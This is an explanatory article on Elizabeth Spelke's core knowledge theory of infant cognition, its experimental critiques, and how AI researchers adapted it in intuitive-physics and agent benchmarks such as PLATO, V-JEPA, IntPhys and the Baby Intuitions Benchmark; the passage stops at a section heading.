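# Elizabeth Spelke's influence on AI research inspired by infant cognition

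## Spelke's account of infant knowledge and how it reached AI

Elizabeth Spelke is a developmental psychologist at Harvard University who has studied infants' minds since the 1970s. She argues that humans begin life with a few separate systems of knowledge, each about one kind of thing, such as objects or places, and that later learning builds on them. She calls these systems core knowledge. Infants cannot describe what they know, so she and her colleagues infer it from behaviour, mainly from how long an infant looks at an event.

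AI researchers have used Spelke's list of what infants know as a specification for machines with common sense. They have also used the infant experiments to test machines, because the experiments don't require language. Psychologists dispute both the list and the experiments, and those disputes also apply to the AI research based on them.

### The six systems

Spelke (2022), in *What Babies Know*, names six systems, which deal with places, objects, number, forms (the shapes and uses of plants and, by extension, of tools), agents who act on things, and social beings who share experiences with one another. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, replaces forms with geometry, and Spelke (2026) also lists geometry in the abstract of a talk at Rutgers University.

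Spelke calls a system "core" if it has several properties that she thinks go together. Each system handles one domain and picks out abstract properties in it. It works from the infant's first informative encounter with the things in that domain, which is what she means by innate. Other animals share it. She traces the place system, for example, to an ancestor that humans and fish shared some 500 million years ago. A core system also runs automatically and outside awareness, and it continues to do so in adults whatever they come to believe, so core knowledge falls somewhere between perception and belief. Adults believe that the earth moves around the sun with nothing pushing it, but on Spelke's account their object system still represents lifeless things as changing their motion only on contact.

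For objects, the principles are cohesion, continuity and contact. Cohesion means that an object moves as one connected, bounded body. Continuity means that it keeps existing when out of sight and travels along an unbroken path. Contact means that inanimate objects act on each other only by touching. Spelke adds solidity, the principle that two objects cannot occupy the same space at once. AI researchers call such expectations intuitive physics.

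Infants reason about agents with a separate set of principles, expecting them to pursue goals and to do so by an efficient path. AI researchers classify these expectations as commonsense psychology. In one experiment that Spelke describes, three-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier for an object, which lit up when touched. The experimenters then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the hand still took the detour, which was now unnecessary. They showed no such effect if the object had lit up without contact from the hand, so the expectation of efficiency seems to depend on seeing the agent cause something.

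All of this knowledge lacks detail. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out from behind a screen one at a time. When the screen lifted to reveal a single object, the infants looked no longer than when it revealed two. They had noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe, but they did not use it to count the objects. A machine with an infant's core knowledge would therefore have quite general knowledge with some surprising gaps.

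### The rotating screen

Many of these claims rest on a method called violation of expectation. The experimenter shows an event that breaks a principle and a matched event that does not, then compares how much each surprises the observer. With infants, the measure of surprise is looking time.

In a classic study, *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) challenged the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. He had concluded that infants younger than about nine months do not understand that hidden objects persist, because they will not lift a cloth to get a toy underneath. But lifting a cloth and then grasping a toy takes two coordinated actions, which young infants may be unable to combine. Baillargeon and her colleagues wanted a test that required no action except looking.

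Twenty-one infants, each about five months old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a stage. The screen swung up and away from the infant through 180 degrees, then back. The experimenters repeated this until the infant's looking time had dropped by half, which took about seven trials on average. Psychologists call this habituation. It is one form of familiarization, the phase before the test in which the observer can form an expectation.

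The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box, and swung back. In the impossible event, it continued through the full 180 degrees as if the box were not there, then swung back to reveal the box intact in its original place. To create this illusion, the experimenters used two identical stages and a one-way mirror, and switched the lights from one stage to the other in mid-swing.

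Infants tend to look longer at whatever is new to them, and a critic could attribute almost any result to this preference. So the experimenters gave the impossible event the same 180-degree swing that the infants had already watched until they were bored, and gave the possible event a shorter, unfamiliar swing. An infant who forgot the box once it was out of sight should have found the possible event newer and looked longer at it. Only an infant who kept the box in mind had a reason to look longer at the impossible event.

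The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials. They might simply have preferred watching a larger swing, so the experimenters showed 22 other infants the same two swings with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it. These infants had no overall preference, though those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials only.

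Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box still exists in its place and that one solid object cannot pass through another. The test cannot separate these two pieces of knowledge, because an infant who lacked either one would have had no reason to be surprised.

### What longer looking measures

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered a rival explanation that does not require infants to know anything about objects. Infants who have not finished taking in an event may prefer to see more of it rather than something new, and in the screen study the impossible event repeated the 180-degree swing they had already seen.

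Their model makes the problem exact. Let L be an infant's general level of looking. Let S be the effect of a change in the swing since habituation, B the effect of a change in whether the box is present, and P the effect of seeing something impossible. Each effect is added when the change or the impossibility occurs and subtracted when it does not. After habituation to the plain 180-degree swing, the predictions are:

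- impossible event: L − S + B + P
- possible event: L + S + B − P

The difference, 2P − 2S, is positive if infants are surprised by impossibility (P above zero), but also if P is zero and infants prefer the familiar swing (S below zero). Longer looking at the impossible event is therefore consistent with either explanation.

To separate the effect of impossibility from those of novelty and familiarity, Bogartz and colleagues habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events (the plain full swing, the possible event or the impossible event). They then tested every infant on all three, plus a short swing with no box. Novelty and familiarity accounted for the looking times, and impossibility had no additional effect. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had fewer familiarization trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the novelty and familiarity account predicts.

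This is a serious challenge, though the results from the 1985 control group count somewhat against it. With the box out of the way, neither swing is impossible, so P drops out and the predicted difference is −2S. If a preference for the familiar swing had produced the original result, the control infants should have shown it too, and overall they did not. The screen study cannot establish object permanence on its own, and Spelke does not claim that it can. She writes that no single experiment in her field settles what infants know, and that conclusions come from many studies that agree.

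In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) compared six-month-olds' reactions to a new object with their reactions when someone had secretly swapped one object for another. Looking time increased in both cases, but social looking, a measure of infants' looks toward other people, was higher after the secret swap. The infants had therefore registered a difference that looking time, the standard measure, did not show. Tests of AI models can have the same weakness, since a model may predict a video badly because the images are unfamiliar, whether or not anything impossible happens in it.

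Researchers have had difficulty finding signs of infants' surprise other than longer looking. In a commentary on Spelke's *Précis*, Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler point out that infants' faces often show no surprise at events they look at for longer, and that looking times support conclusions about groups but not about any one infant. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) reports that the pupils of nine- to ten-month-olds did not provide clear evidence of a response to unexpected events across domains. Because pupil response is a different measure, this result does not overturn the looking-time findings, but it also does not give the method the additional support it could have used.

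Paulus (2022) thinks infant psychology should give up violation of expectation because the assumptions behind it are too shaky. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool that researchers have used in thousands of studies. *The violation-of-expectation paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) reviews and answers the usual criticisms. Baillargeon also ran the screen study.

Spelke replies to Adolph and Schmuckler that young infants explore by looking, at an age when they can do little else, and that her conclusions do not depend on evidence from looking. Infants who reach for objects in the dark show similar knowledge. Newly hatched chicks do too, and experimenters can control their experience from the start. This seems the best answer available, though it is stronger for objects than for some other systems. For social knowledge, she concedes that the behaviour of very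 young infants is hard to interpret.

Spelke also admits that experiments on continuity sometimes fail to replicate when infants watch video instead of real objects. She guesses that infants have learned from screens not to expect continuity, since objects on television jump about at every cut. This matters for AI because machine versions of these tests nearly always use video.

### Whether "core" explains anything

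In their commentary, David Moore and David Lewkowicz accept much of the evidence but object to Spelke's theory. They argue that people who call an ability core, or innate, stop asking how it develops. In their view, every ability develops through an interaction between genes and surroundings that starts at conception, so being present at birth does not make an ability special. They add that many of the experiments test infants who are months old and have had plenty of time to learn, and that raising an animal without a particular experience shows, at most, that the ability can develop without that experience.

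Spelke answers that their standard is impossible to meet, because no one can raise an animal without any stimulation. And if a theory treats learning as the explanation until someone rules it out, nobody has a reason to run experiments on learning. She prefers a narrower definition, under which a system is innate if it works in the infant's first effective encounters with information about the things the system represents. This definition can be tested, and chicks have passed some of the tests.

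Moore and Lewkowicz have the stronger argument about mechanism for now, though Spelke does offer a proposal. Before their eyes open, fetal mice show waves of neural activity that resemble the visual flow of moving through a scene. Spelke's guess is that similar activity might rehearse the motions of solid objects before birth.

In another commentary, Brian Scholl argues that the systems are simply part of perception. Spelke disagrees because finding one's way, or knowing who is close to whom, depends on lasting memories of things that are out of sight. In her March 2026 talk, she returned to this objection and also addressed the claims that the systems interact too much to count as separate modules and that they do not help children learn what schools teach.

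### From the infant laboratory to AI

Spelke's ideas reached AI mainly through the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a research centre at MIT funded by the US National Science Foundation, where she is an investigator. There she worked with Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of thought at MIT, and Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist with similar interests. Influence went both ways. In the acknowledgments of her book, Spelke lists Tenenbaum among five younger scientists who profoundly shaped her thinking. In his endorsement of the book, Tenenbaum recommends her picture of the mind to anyone trying to build human-like AI.

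In a 2017 paper, *Mind games*, Ullman, Spelke, Peter Battaglia and Tenenbaum proposed that core knowledge might work like the physics engine of a video game. As Spelke explains the idea, such a program holds a rough description of a scene as a set of objects, each with a size, coarse shape, mass, position and motion. At each time step, it applies approximate Newtonian mechanics to calculate where each object will be next. It can run forward to predict what a ball will do behind a screen, or in reverse to infer the hidden facts, such as an object's weight or location, that would best explain what the infant sees.

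The same approach works for agents if the engine simulates a planner that weighs effort against reward. Spelke, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Shari Liu tested a consequence of this with ten-month-olds, who watched a character work harder to reach one target than another. When both targets were then equally easy to reach, the infants looked longer if the character went for the one it had worked less hard for, apparently because they had inferred its preferences from its effort.

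Also in 2017, Brenden Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman brought these ideas to a wide AI audience in *Building machines that learn and think like people*. They objected that neural networks at the time needed far more experience than people do. One network had played an Atari game for about 924 hours, while the human it was compared with had practised for two. They proposed giving machines "start-up software" like a child's, meaning intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, and having them learn by building causal models on top of it. They left open whether this software is innate or learned very early, because either way a child has it before attempting anything like an Atari game. AI researchers could therefore use Spelke's list without siding with her against Moore and Lewkowicz. DeepMind's PLATO, a model that learns intuitive physics from video, and DARPA's Machine Common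 Sense program both drew on the same infant research.

François Chollet, then at Google, put the list to a different use in 2019, when he drew on it to design his ARC test. In each ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The puzzles assume only a basic grasp of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, which Chollet took from core knowledge. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on the original version in December 2024, using a very large amount of computation, and Chollet and his colleagues have since released harder versions.

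Moira Dillon, a developmental psychologist at New York University, provides a more direct link to the infant laboratory. She worked with Spelke on a large study of mathematics games for preschool children in India, and later built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with Lake and others. Spelke cites that benchmark as an example of how data from infants could help researchers judge between computational models of infants' minds.

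Spelke has written little about AI. In her 2022 book, she describes machines that beat people at chess and Go by processing more information than anyone could gather in a lifetime. She says young children get their commonsense understanding from far less information, and learn quickly and flexibly. She attributes this to core knowledge and to the ability to learn a language and use it to combine concepts that the core systems keep separate. AI researchers who cite her have mostly taken up the idea of core knowledge.

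She wrote this before chatbots became widespread, and AI has since gone far beyond board games. But she was comparing how much information learners need, and a machine that improves by taking in more information does not answer that point. Tenenbaum still makes it. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that there is far more to intelligence than language, and cites young children as evidence. According to MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, he said at an MIT symposium that today's AI "can start very dumb and become very smart," whereas people are intelligent about simple things from the start. Spelke's own recent talks have been about children. The abstract for her Rutgers talk calls them probably "the most prodigious learners on earth" and does not mention machines.

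## DeepMind's PLATO and machine tests of intuitive physics

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took a test and a design idea from infant research. In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) adapted experiments by Baillargeon, Spelke and others into test videos called the Physical Concepts dataset. They then built PLATO, a neural network that predicts how a video will continue by treating the scene as separate objects. In announcing the work, they said that they first needed a way to measure a machine's understanding of physics, and that developmental psychologists had spent decades studying what infants know about it.

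### The spliced videos

The dataset tests five expectations, each with its own impossible event:

- Continuity: a ball rolls behind two pillars in turn but never appears in the gap between them.
- Object persistence: a plank falls onto a box and comes to rest flat on the floor, as if the box had vanished.
- Solidity: a tall block drops into a container and sinks out of sight, through the bottom and the floor.
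- Unchangeableness: a curtain falls in front of a row of objects and rises to show a different arrangement.
- Directional inertia: a ball hits a heavy block at an angle and rolls back the way it came, when it should bounce off to the other side.

For each expectation there are 5,000 sets of four videos, two possible and two impossible. In one possible video for object persistence, a plank falls onto a box and stays propped on it. In the other, the plank falls onto bare floor and lies flat. The researchers made the impossible videos by cutting both at a frame they share and swapping the endings. In one, the plank falls onto the box but ends up flat. In the other, it falls onto bare floor but ends up propped on a box that was not there before.

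Splicing ensures that every frame and every pair of adjacent frames in the impossible videos also occurs in the possible ones. A model therefore has to relate what happened before the cut to what happens after it. It cannot succeed by detecting a strange image or an object that appears or disappears between one frame and the next. As a check, Piloto and colleagues ran a predictor that learns nothing and predicts that each frame will repeat the last, and they found no systematic bias in the videos. Bogartz and colleagues had objected that infants might be responding to how new or familiar a display was. Using the same images in both kinds of video removes much of that problem for machines.

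The test of the rule that objects keep their properties is weaker than the other four, because the objects could in principle have traded places behind the curtain without breaking the rule. The infant study that inspired this test avoided the problem by hiding each object behind its own screen.

The matching method came from *IntPhys* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018), an earlier benchmark, or fixed set of test items for comparing systems. It combines two beginnings with two endings to make sets of four videos with identical frames. It covers object permanence, constant shape and continuous motion, and DARPA's Machine Common Sense program adopted it for its first evaluation. In some IntPhys videos, however, an object appears or disappears in plain view, so a system can find the answer by comparing two adjacent frames. Some later tests have the same weakness. *LeWorldModel*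 (2026) reports that a model's surprise rises when an object jumps to a random place, but a model could detect that jump without remembering hidden objects.

### ADEPT

Spelke co-authored another forerunner, *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019). The team built a model called ADEPT and tested it on eight scenarios from infant research, including the rotating screen. According to MIT News, they wanted "to build infant cognition into artificial-intelligence agents."

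ADEPT implements the game-engine proposal from *Mind games*. A neural network finds the objects in each frame and reduces them to rough shapes, mostly ellipsoids. A ready-made physics engine then calculates where they should go. The model maintains many hypotheses about the scene at once, including where hidden objects are, and gives more weight to those that fit the video. Its surprise score at each moment depends on how improbable the new frame is under those hypotheses. Because its shapes are rough, ADEPT can handle unfamiliar objects, but it loses information about what kind of thing each one is. Smith and colleagues compare this to the infants who did not use the difference between a duck and a shoe to count objects.

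On average, ADEPT distinguished surprising videos from ordinary ones 79 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the best of three networks that did not represent objects explicitly, though that network beat ADEPT on the rotating screen. Smith and colleagues had built a physics engine into ADEPT, which PLATO does not have, so ADEPT's results could not show whether a machine can learn physics from what it sees.

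### Relative surprise

PLATO predicts each frame of a video from the frames before it. Its surprise score is the squared error of those predictions, pixel by pixel, added up over the whole video. For each set of four, the researchers add the scores of the two impossible videos (I) and those of the two possible ones (P), and calculate:

relative surprise = (I − P) / (I + P)

Suppose the prediction error is 104.4 for the impossible videos and 95.6 for the possible ones. The difference is 8.8 and the sum is 200, so relative surprise is 8.8 divided by 200, or 0.044. This is PLATO's mean for continuity, and it corresponds to about 9 percent more error on the impossible videos. Dividing by the sum adjusts for scenes that are hard to predict whether or not anything impossible happens, such as those with fast objects.

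The researchers also report accuracy, the share of sets in which I is larger than P by any amount. Guessing would give 50 percent. The two measures can give different impressions. For unchangeableness, PLATO's mean relative surprise was only 0.007, or about 1.4 percent more error, but its accuracy was 66 percent.

### How PLATO predicts a scene

PLATO starts with a video frame and its segmentation masks, which label each pixel with the object it belongs to. A first network compresses the visible part of each object into an object code of 16 numbers, and learns by reconstructing the object from the code. PLATO can represent up to eight objects, including the floor.

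The codes go into an object buffer, which stores every earlier code for each object. A second network, the predictor, has one memory slot per object. At each step it calculates how the objects affect one another, updates the slots and predicts each object's code for the next frame. The first network turns these codes back into an image, which the researchers compare with the real frame.

The researchers generated 300,000 two-second training videos in which simple shapes roll, collide, topple from stacks and fall into containers. None shows a test event. The article's main text equates the videos to about 52 days of visual experience, but the calculation in its Methods gives just under seven days of continuous video, or about 21 days at eight hours of viewing a day.

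Piloto and colleagues compared PLATO with a network that compresses the whole scene into one code of 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object codes combined. The network's predictor has about four million more adjustable parameters than PLATO's. The table shows mean accuracy over five training runs.

| Expectation | PLATO | Object-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 0.891 | 0.705 |
| Directional inertia | 0.727 | 0.694 |
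| Object persistence | 0.678 | 0.509 |
| Solidity | 0.719 | 0.503 |
| Unchangeableness | 0.656 | 0.493 |

The object-free model scored at chance on the last three. On inertia, its average score nearly matched PLATO's, but its runs varied so much that the score is not reliably above chance. Inertia is the only test in which nothing is hidden, so separate object codes may help most when a model has to track something out of sight. However, the object-free model also scored fairly well on continuity.

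The comparison is not quite even because only PLATO received the segmentation masks. Its advantage could come partly from this extra information and not just from keeping objects separate. The researchers reply that networks in the IntPhys study that used masks but did not process objects individually still failed most of the tests.

PLATO also did well on objects and movements absent from its training. Without retraining, it scored 0.965 and 0.79 on two versions of ADEPT's rotating screen, and 0.765 on a ball that seems to pass through a wall. These results are encouraging, but the ADEPT videos are not spliced. A screen that swings all the way over moves more than one that stops at a box, and the extra movement alone could raise the prediction error. The 1985 infant study addressed a similar concern by including a control group with the box out of the way.

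### Physics learned, objects given

Before its predictor had any training, PLATO scored 0.504, so object codes alone do not produce the effect. After the predictor trained on 50,000 videos, about 28 hours of footage, PLATO scored 0.752, and more videos brought no clear improvement. However, the network that makes the object codes had already trained on images from all 300,000 videos.

On Spelke's account, the object system lets infants pick out objects and leads them to expect that objects will move continuously and not pass through each other. PLATO learned these expectations about movement from video, but the researchers picked out the objects for it. Scientific American's *AI Learns What an Infant Knows about the Physical World* described the model as having the inherent knowledge that psychologists think babies are born with. This overstates what was built in, because PLATO had to learn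 continuity and solidity, which are part of that knowledge.

The researchers also kept the masks in the same order throughout each video. When a ball rolled behind a pillar and came out again, its code went back into the same slot, so PLATO never had to work out that it was the same ball. Riochet and colleagues shuffled the masks from frame to frame in IntPhys because they regard linking an object to its earlier appearances as part of the problem of object permanence. By that standard, PLATO had some help with what two of its tests, continuity and persistence, are meant to measure.

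Piloto and colleagues conclude that visual learning is enough to produce some central physical concepts if the learner already represents what it sees as objects, though they do not present PLATO as a model of how children develop. Their conclusion counts against the idea that every principle on Spelke's list must be innate. It is compatible with an innate ability to pick out and follow objects, and if anything suggests that such an ability would be useful.

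### V-JEPA and learning without built-in objects

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested V-JEPA, which, unlike PLATO, has no object slots and receives no masks. V-JEPA learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos. One network turns the video into an abstract code, and another predicts the code of the missing part instead of its pixels, which allows the model to ignore details that nobody could predict. The surprise score is the distance between the predicted code and the actual one.

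V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on IntPhys, 66 percent on the GRASP benchmark and 62 percent on the InfLevel benchmark. Guessing would give 50 percent. A comparable model that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks, and so did two multimodal language models, which take in video and answer in text. Garrido and colleagues concluded that intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge.

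The IntPhys result supports them for machines and fairly simple scenes. But in a detailed analysis, a smaller V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions. These correspond to Spelke's principles of solidity and contact, so the model had learned only part of what she attributes to infants. The GRASP score also seems to depend on the settings. Garrido and colleagues chose the video length that gave each model its best result on each property. With one fixed set of choices, *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7 percent for the original V-JEPA on GRASP, which is no better than guessing, though other fixed settings might have given a higher score.

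The study is weaker evidence about infants. Garrido and colleagues found that 128 hours of unique video were enough for the model to exceed 70 percent accuracy on the IntPhys properties. But they fixed total training at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model saw each video about 2,000 times. By two and a half months of age, infants already look longer at violations of continuity. The V-JEPA results show that a general learning method can acquire such an expectation, but not that babies acquire it that way or could do so in the time they have.

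Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on more realistic input, 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2, a harder successor to IntPhys, while V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored only 52 percent. The researchers suggest that babies could also need to act on the world to learn intuitive physics. But the test was too hard for any of the models, so the scores are weak evidence that babies need more than visual experience, and they don't show whether a child's view of the world is better or worse material to learn from.

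### IntPhys 2 and the results of 2026

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues created *IntPhys 2* (2025) because V-JEPA had nearly reached the maximum score on the original IntPhys benchmark. Three of them, including Garrido, had also worked on the V-JEPA study. The new benchmark keeps the sets of four matched videos but uses realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA's score fell from 98.3 percent on IntPhys to 53.75 percent on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2 did best among the models, with 57.5 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.6 percent. Human viewers, with three people voting on each video, got 96.4 percent right.

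The drop suggests that V-JEPA's success on IntPhys depended on simple scenes. Limited memory may account for some of the drop, because V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time, and the frames showing an object before it was hidden can fall outside that window before the object should reappear. If they do, the model's prediction error won't rise when the object fails to return, regardless of what the model has learned about physics.

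Researchers have since looked inside video models for information that the surprise score misses, by training a small classifier, or probe, to tell possible from impossible events using the model's internal codes. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), simple probes on a large version of V-JEPA 2 scored about 58 percent on IntPhys 2, though they identified which of four visual styles a video had about 98 percent of the time. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reported scores of roughly 55 to 68 percent for every model it tested, including models that generate video.

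V-JEPA 2's results depend heavily on the type of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), it scored 41 percent with a simple probe and 78 percent with one that could weigh different moments in the video. Shuffling the frames lowered the better probe's score by 24 points, so that probe was using the order of events. With a single frame, it scored only about 18 percent, far below chance for a choice between two options, so the scoring must have been different and these results are not directly comparable with the others. Still, V-JEPA 2 seems to hold more information about impossible events than its surprise score indicates, although a trained probe may also do some of the learning itself.

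Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, used DeepMind's Physical Concepts videos to test whether a model's error occurs at the place and time of the violation. They tested four V-JEPA models, two trained on video from children's head cameras and two on large collections of other video. All four scored below 50 percent on directional inertia. PLATO scored 0.727, but it had been trained on animations much like the test videos, so its higher score does not show that built-in objects made the difference.

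In a closer analysis of one of these models partway through its training, the total error and the error at the violation pointed to different videos in 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those pairs, only the total error pointed to the right video, so the model had passed because of something elsewhere in the image. A correct surprise score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even with well-matched videos. Piloto and colleagues found that PLATO's surprise rose at about the moment when each video became impossible, but they did not report where in the image the error was.

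The newest multimodal models still have trouble with a related task, identifying which physical principles a video violates. *PhysVista* (2026) tests this with questions that often have more than one correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave exactly the right set of answers 20.5 percent of the time, up from 14.7 percent for GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so 15.6 percent of the time. Claude scored higher than GPT-6 Sol when partly correct answers received credit. *PhysicsMind* (2026) similarly found that recent models rely on appearances and often violate basic mechanics. Naming a principle is harder than being surprised when something breaks it, and no infant could do it, so a low score on *PhysVista* does not show that a model lacks an infant's expectations.

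### Do machines need built-in objects?

Piloto and colleagues suggest that PLATO did better because separate object codes stop a network from learning patterns that hold only for its training videos. In their early experiments, the object-free model came much closer to PLATO when the training videos closely resembled the tests. If they are right, built-in object codes would matter most to a learner with narrow experience, and wide experience could partly replace them. That would also explain V-JEPA's success. Nobody has tested this idea directly by training both kinds of model on the same natural videos and comparing them on spliced ones.

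A model without object slots may also represent objects in some other way. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) points out that testing whether a model can tell possible from impossible events does not directly measure whether it keeps track of a hidden object. The paper instead tests whether researchers can recover the object's direction from the model's internal codes once the object is out of view.

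Other researchers are working between the two designs. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) adds object slots to a model like V-JEPA and hides whole objects during training, so the model must infer them from the others. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a model without slots. To find an object, it simulates a nudge to one part of the scene and checks what else moves with it. This is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion, but the model learns the regularity from observed motion.

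## Comparing machines with infants on the actions of agents

DeepMind took its tests of PLATO from infant research but compared the model only with other networks. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a test of commonsense psychology, allows a more direct comparison between infants and machines, because both can be tested on the same videos. Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues introduced it in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), with results from three neural networks. Dillon and Lake were the senior members of the team, and DARPA's Machine Common Sense program funded the work.

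### From a reaching hand to a moving shape

The benchmark's goal task comes from a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants aged five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left, with a bear on the right. After the toys were swapped, infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, even though the movement was the same. They seem to have understood the earlier reaches as aimed at the ball rather than at a place.

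The benchmark replaces the hand with a simple coloured shape that moves around a grid, seen from above. The shape has no eyes or limbs, so only its movement suggests that it is an agent. In eight familiarization videos, the agent starts from the same spot and goes to the same one of two objects, which stay in roughly the same places. The objects trade places before the test. In the expected ending, the agent takes a new path to its usual object. In the unexpected ending, it follows its old path and arrives at the other object. An observer that remembered only the route should find the unexpected ending more familiar, so a simple preference for novelty would favour the expected ending, as in the 1985 screen study.

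The other five tasks have the same format:

- New agent: after an agent has repeatedly chosen one object, it should be more surprising if that agent switches to the other object than if a newcomer goes there.
- Blocked goal: a switch should be less surprising when walls have closed off the preferred object than when the agent could reach either one.
- Efficient path: an agent that has been going around a barrier should take a shorter path once the barrier is gone.
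- Inefficient agent: this task asks what an observer expects of an agent that has been taking detours with nothing in its way.
- Tool use: an agent that has been using a key to remove a barrier around an object should ignore the key when the barrier no longer blocks the object.

A model's surprise score is its highest prediction error during the test video. The model gets a pair right if this score is higher for the unexpected ending, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

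The benchmark comes with 28,000 training episodes, each consisting of nine short videos. In 10,000 of them, an agent crosses the grid to a single object, and in another 10,000, it consistently chooses one of two objects next to it. The rest show one agent replacing another, or an agent using a key to leave an enclosure. All the training episodes end as expected. Developers may also train a model on other material or build knowledge into it.

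The test scenes are designed to differ from the training scenes. In the goal task, for instance, a model has to combine what it learned about crossing the grid with what it learned about preferences, which it has seen only when the objects were near the agent. If the test scenes matched the training scenes, a model could pass by continuing familiar patterns of movement without representing a goal. Infants get no training set and see only the eight familiarization videos before each test, though they already have months of experience with people.

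### Shortcuts behind the 2021 scores

Two of the three networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next video frame. On the goal task they scored 26.3, 48.3 and 47.6 percent. The score of 26.3 is too far below 50 to be the result of guessing. That network had learned where the agent usually went instead of which object it went to, so the expected ending fit its predictions less well than the unexpected one in about three-quarters of the pairs. In about 70 percent of trials, the other two predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever one it had chosen before.

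All three networks scored above 92 percent on efficient paths. They had learned to find the shortest route, but they mostly expected every agent to take it, including agents that had been taking detours. On tool use, the networks scored 98.8 percent or more when there was no barrier in the scene, because they could succeed by just expecting the agent to go straight to the object. When a barrier blocked the object and the agent needed the key, they scored between 47.1 and 62.9 percent.

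### Eleven-month-olds on Zoom

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed a selection of the videos to 11-month-olds at home over Zoom. Parents closed their eyes, and an experimenter who did not know which video was playing recorded how long the infant looked. Each video froze on its last frame until the infant looked away for two seconds or until a minute had passed. The main experiment had 58 infants and 288 sessions, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

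The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in the goal task (p = .049) and the efficient-path task (p = .008). Their looking times did not differ reliably in the blocked-goal task (p = .891), the inefficient-agent task (p = .119) or the tool task (p = .853). In the new-agent task they tended to look longer at the *expected* ending (p = .071). Across all six tasks together, they did not look reliably longer at unexpected endings.

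With six tests, a common correction for multiple comparisons requires a p value below about .008. The efficient-path result roughly meets that standard. The goal result does not, but a smaller first experiment (p = .040) and Woodward's study found the same effect.

The researchers offer explanations for the tasks that infants failed. In the blocked-goal task, the walls moved between familiarization and test, so infants might have thought the agent was in a new place where its old preference need not apply. In the new-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected ending, and its novelty could have held infants' attention. Earlier studies avoided this by showing the new agent in both endings. Infants had also never used a key like the one in the study, whereas in earlier experiments they succeeded with familiar tools or tools they had first tried out themselves. These explanations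 are plausible and easy to test, but for now they are guesses.

### Did the infants beat the machines?

In *Human babies still show more common sense than AI*, Akpan (2023) told Gothamist's readers that infants could still outperform the machines. This is true of the goal task, where infants expected the agent to pursue an object and none of the networks predicted this. On efficient paths, the networks showed an even stronger effect than the infants. Some also seemed to succeed on blocked goals and tool use, where the infants showed no effect. Stojnić and colleagues attribute these successes to shortcuts. The tool results support this explanation, because the networks did well only when there was no barrier in the test scene.

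The researchers also measured how closely each network matched the infants. They put looking times and surprise scores on a common scale, where zero means no difference between the two endings, and calculated the typical gap between each network and the infants across the six tasks. The gap was 0.297 for the video network, and 0.319 and 0.492 for the other two. An imaginary observer that was never surprised by anything would have matched the infants more closely, with a gap of 0.143.

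Infants may still have expectations despite this result. The imaginary observer's gap is the typical size of the infants' own response, which was small. A model's gap also grows when it reacts more strongly than the infants did, even in the right direction. A model with exactly the infants' pattern of surprise, but three times as strong, would have a gap of 0.286, about the same as the video network's. The gaps are therefore weak evidence of which observer reasons more like an infant, but they do show that the infants' average responses were too weak to serve as a precise target.

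Stojnić and colleagues claim a second advantage for infants, that they expect efficiency even from agents that have been inefficient, but this claim is much less secure. Infants did not look reliably longer when an inefficient agent continued to take detours. The researchers base the claim on a comparison with the efficient-path task, which found no significant difference between the two (p = .484). That does not show that the effects are equal, and the data would also fit infants who had only a weak expectation or none. Earlier results are also mixed. In one study, infants did not expect an inefficient agent to become efficient when an obstacle disappeared, but in a study by Shari Liu and Spelke, they did when a new obstacle appeared. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's changing walls might have produced the expectation weakly, or in only some infants.

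### Dillon's case for infant knowledge in AI

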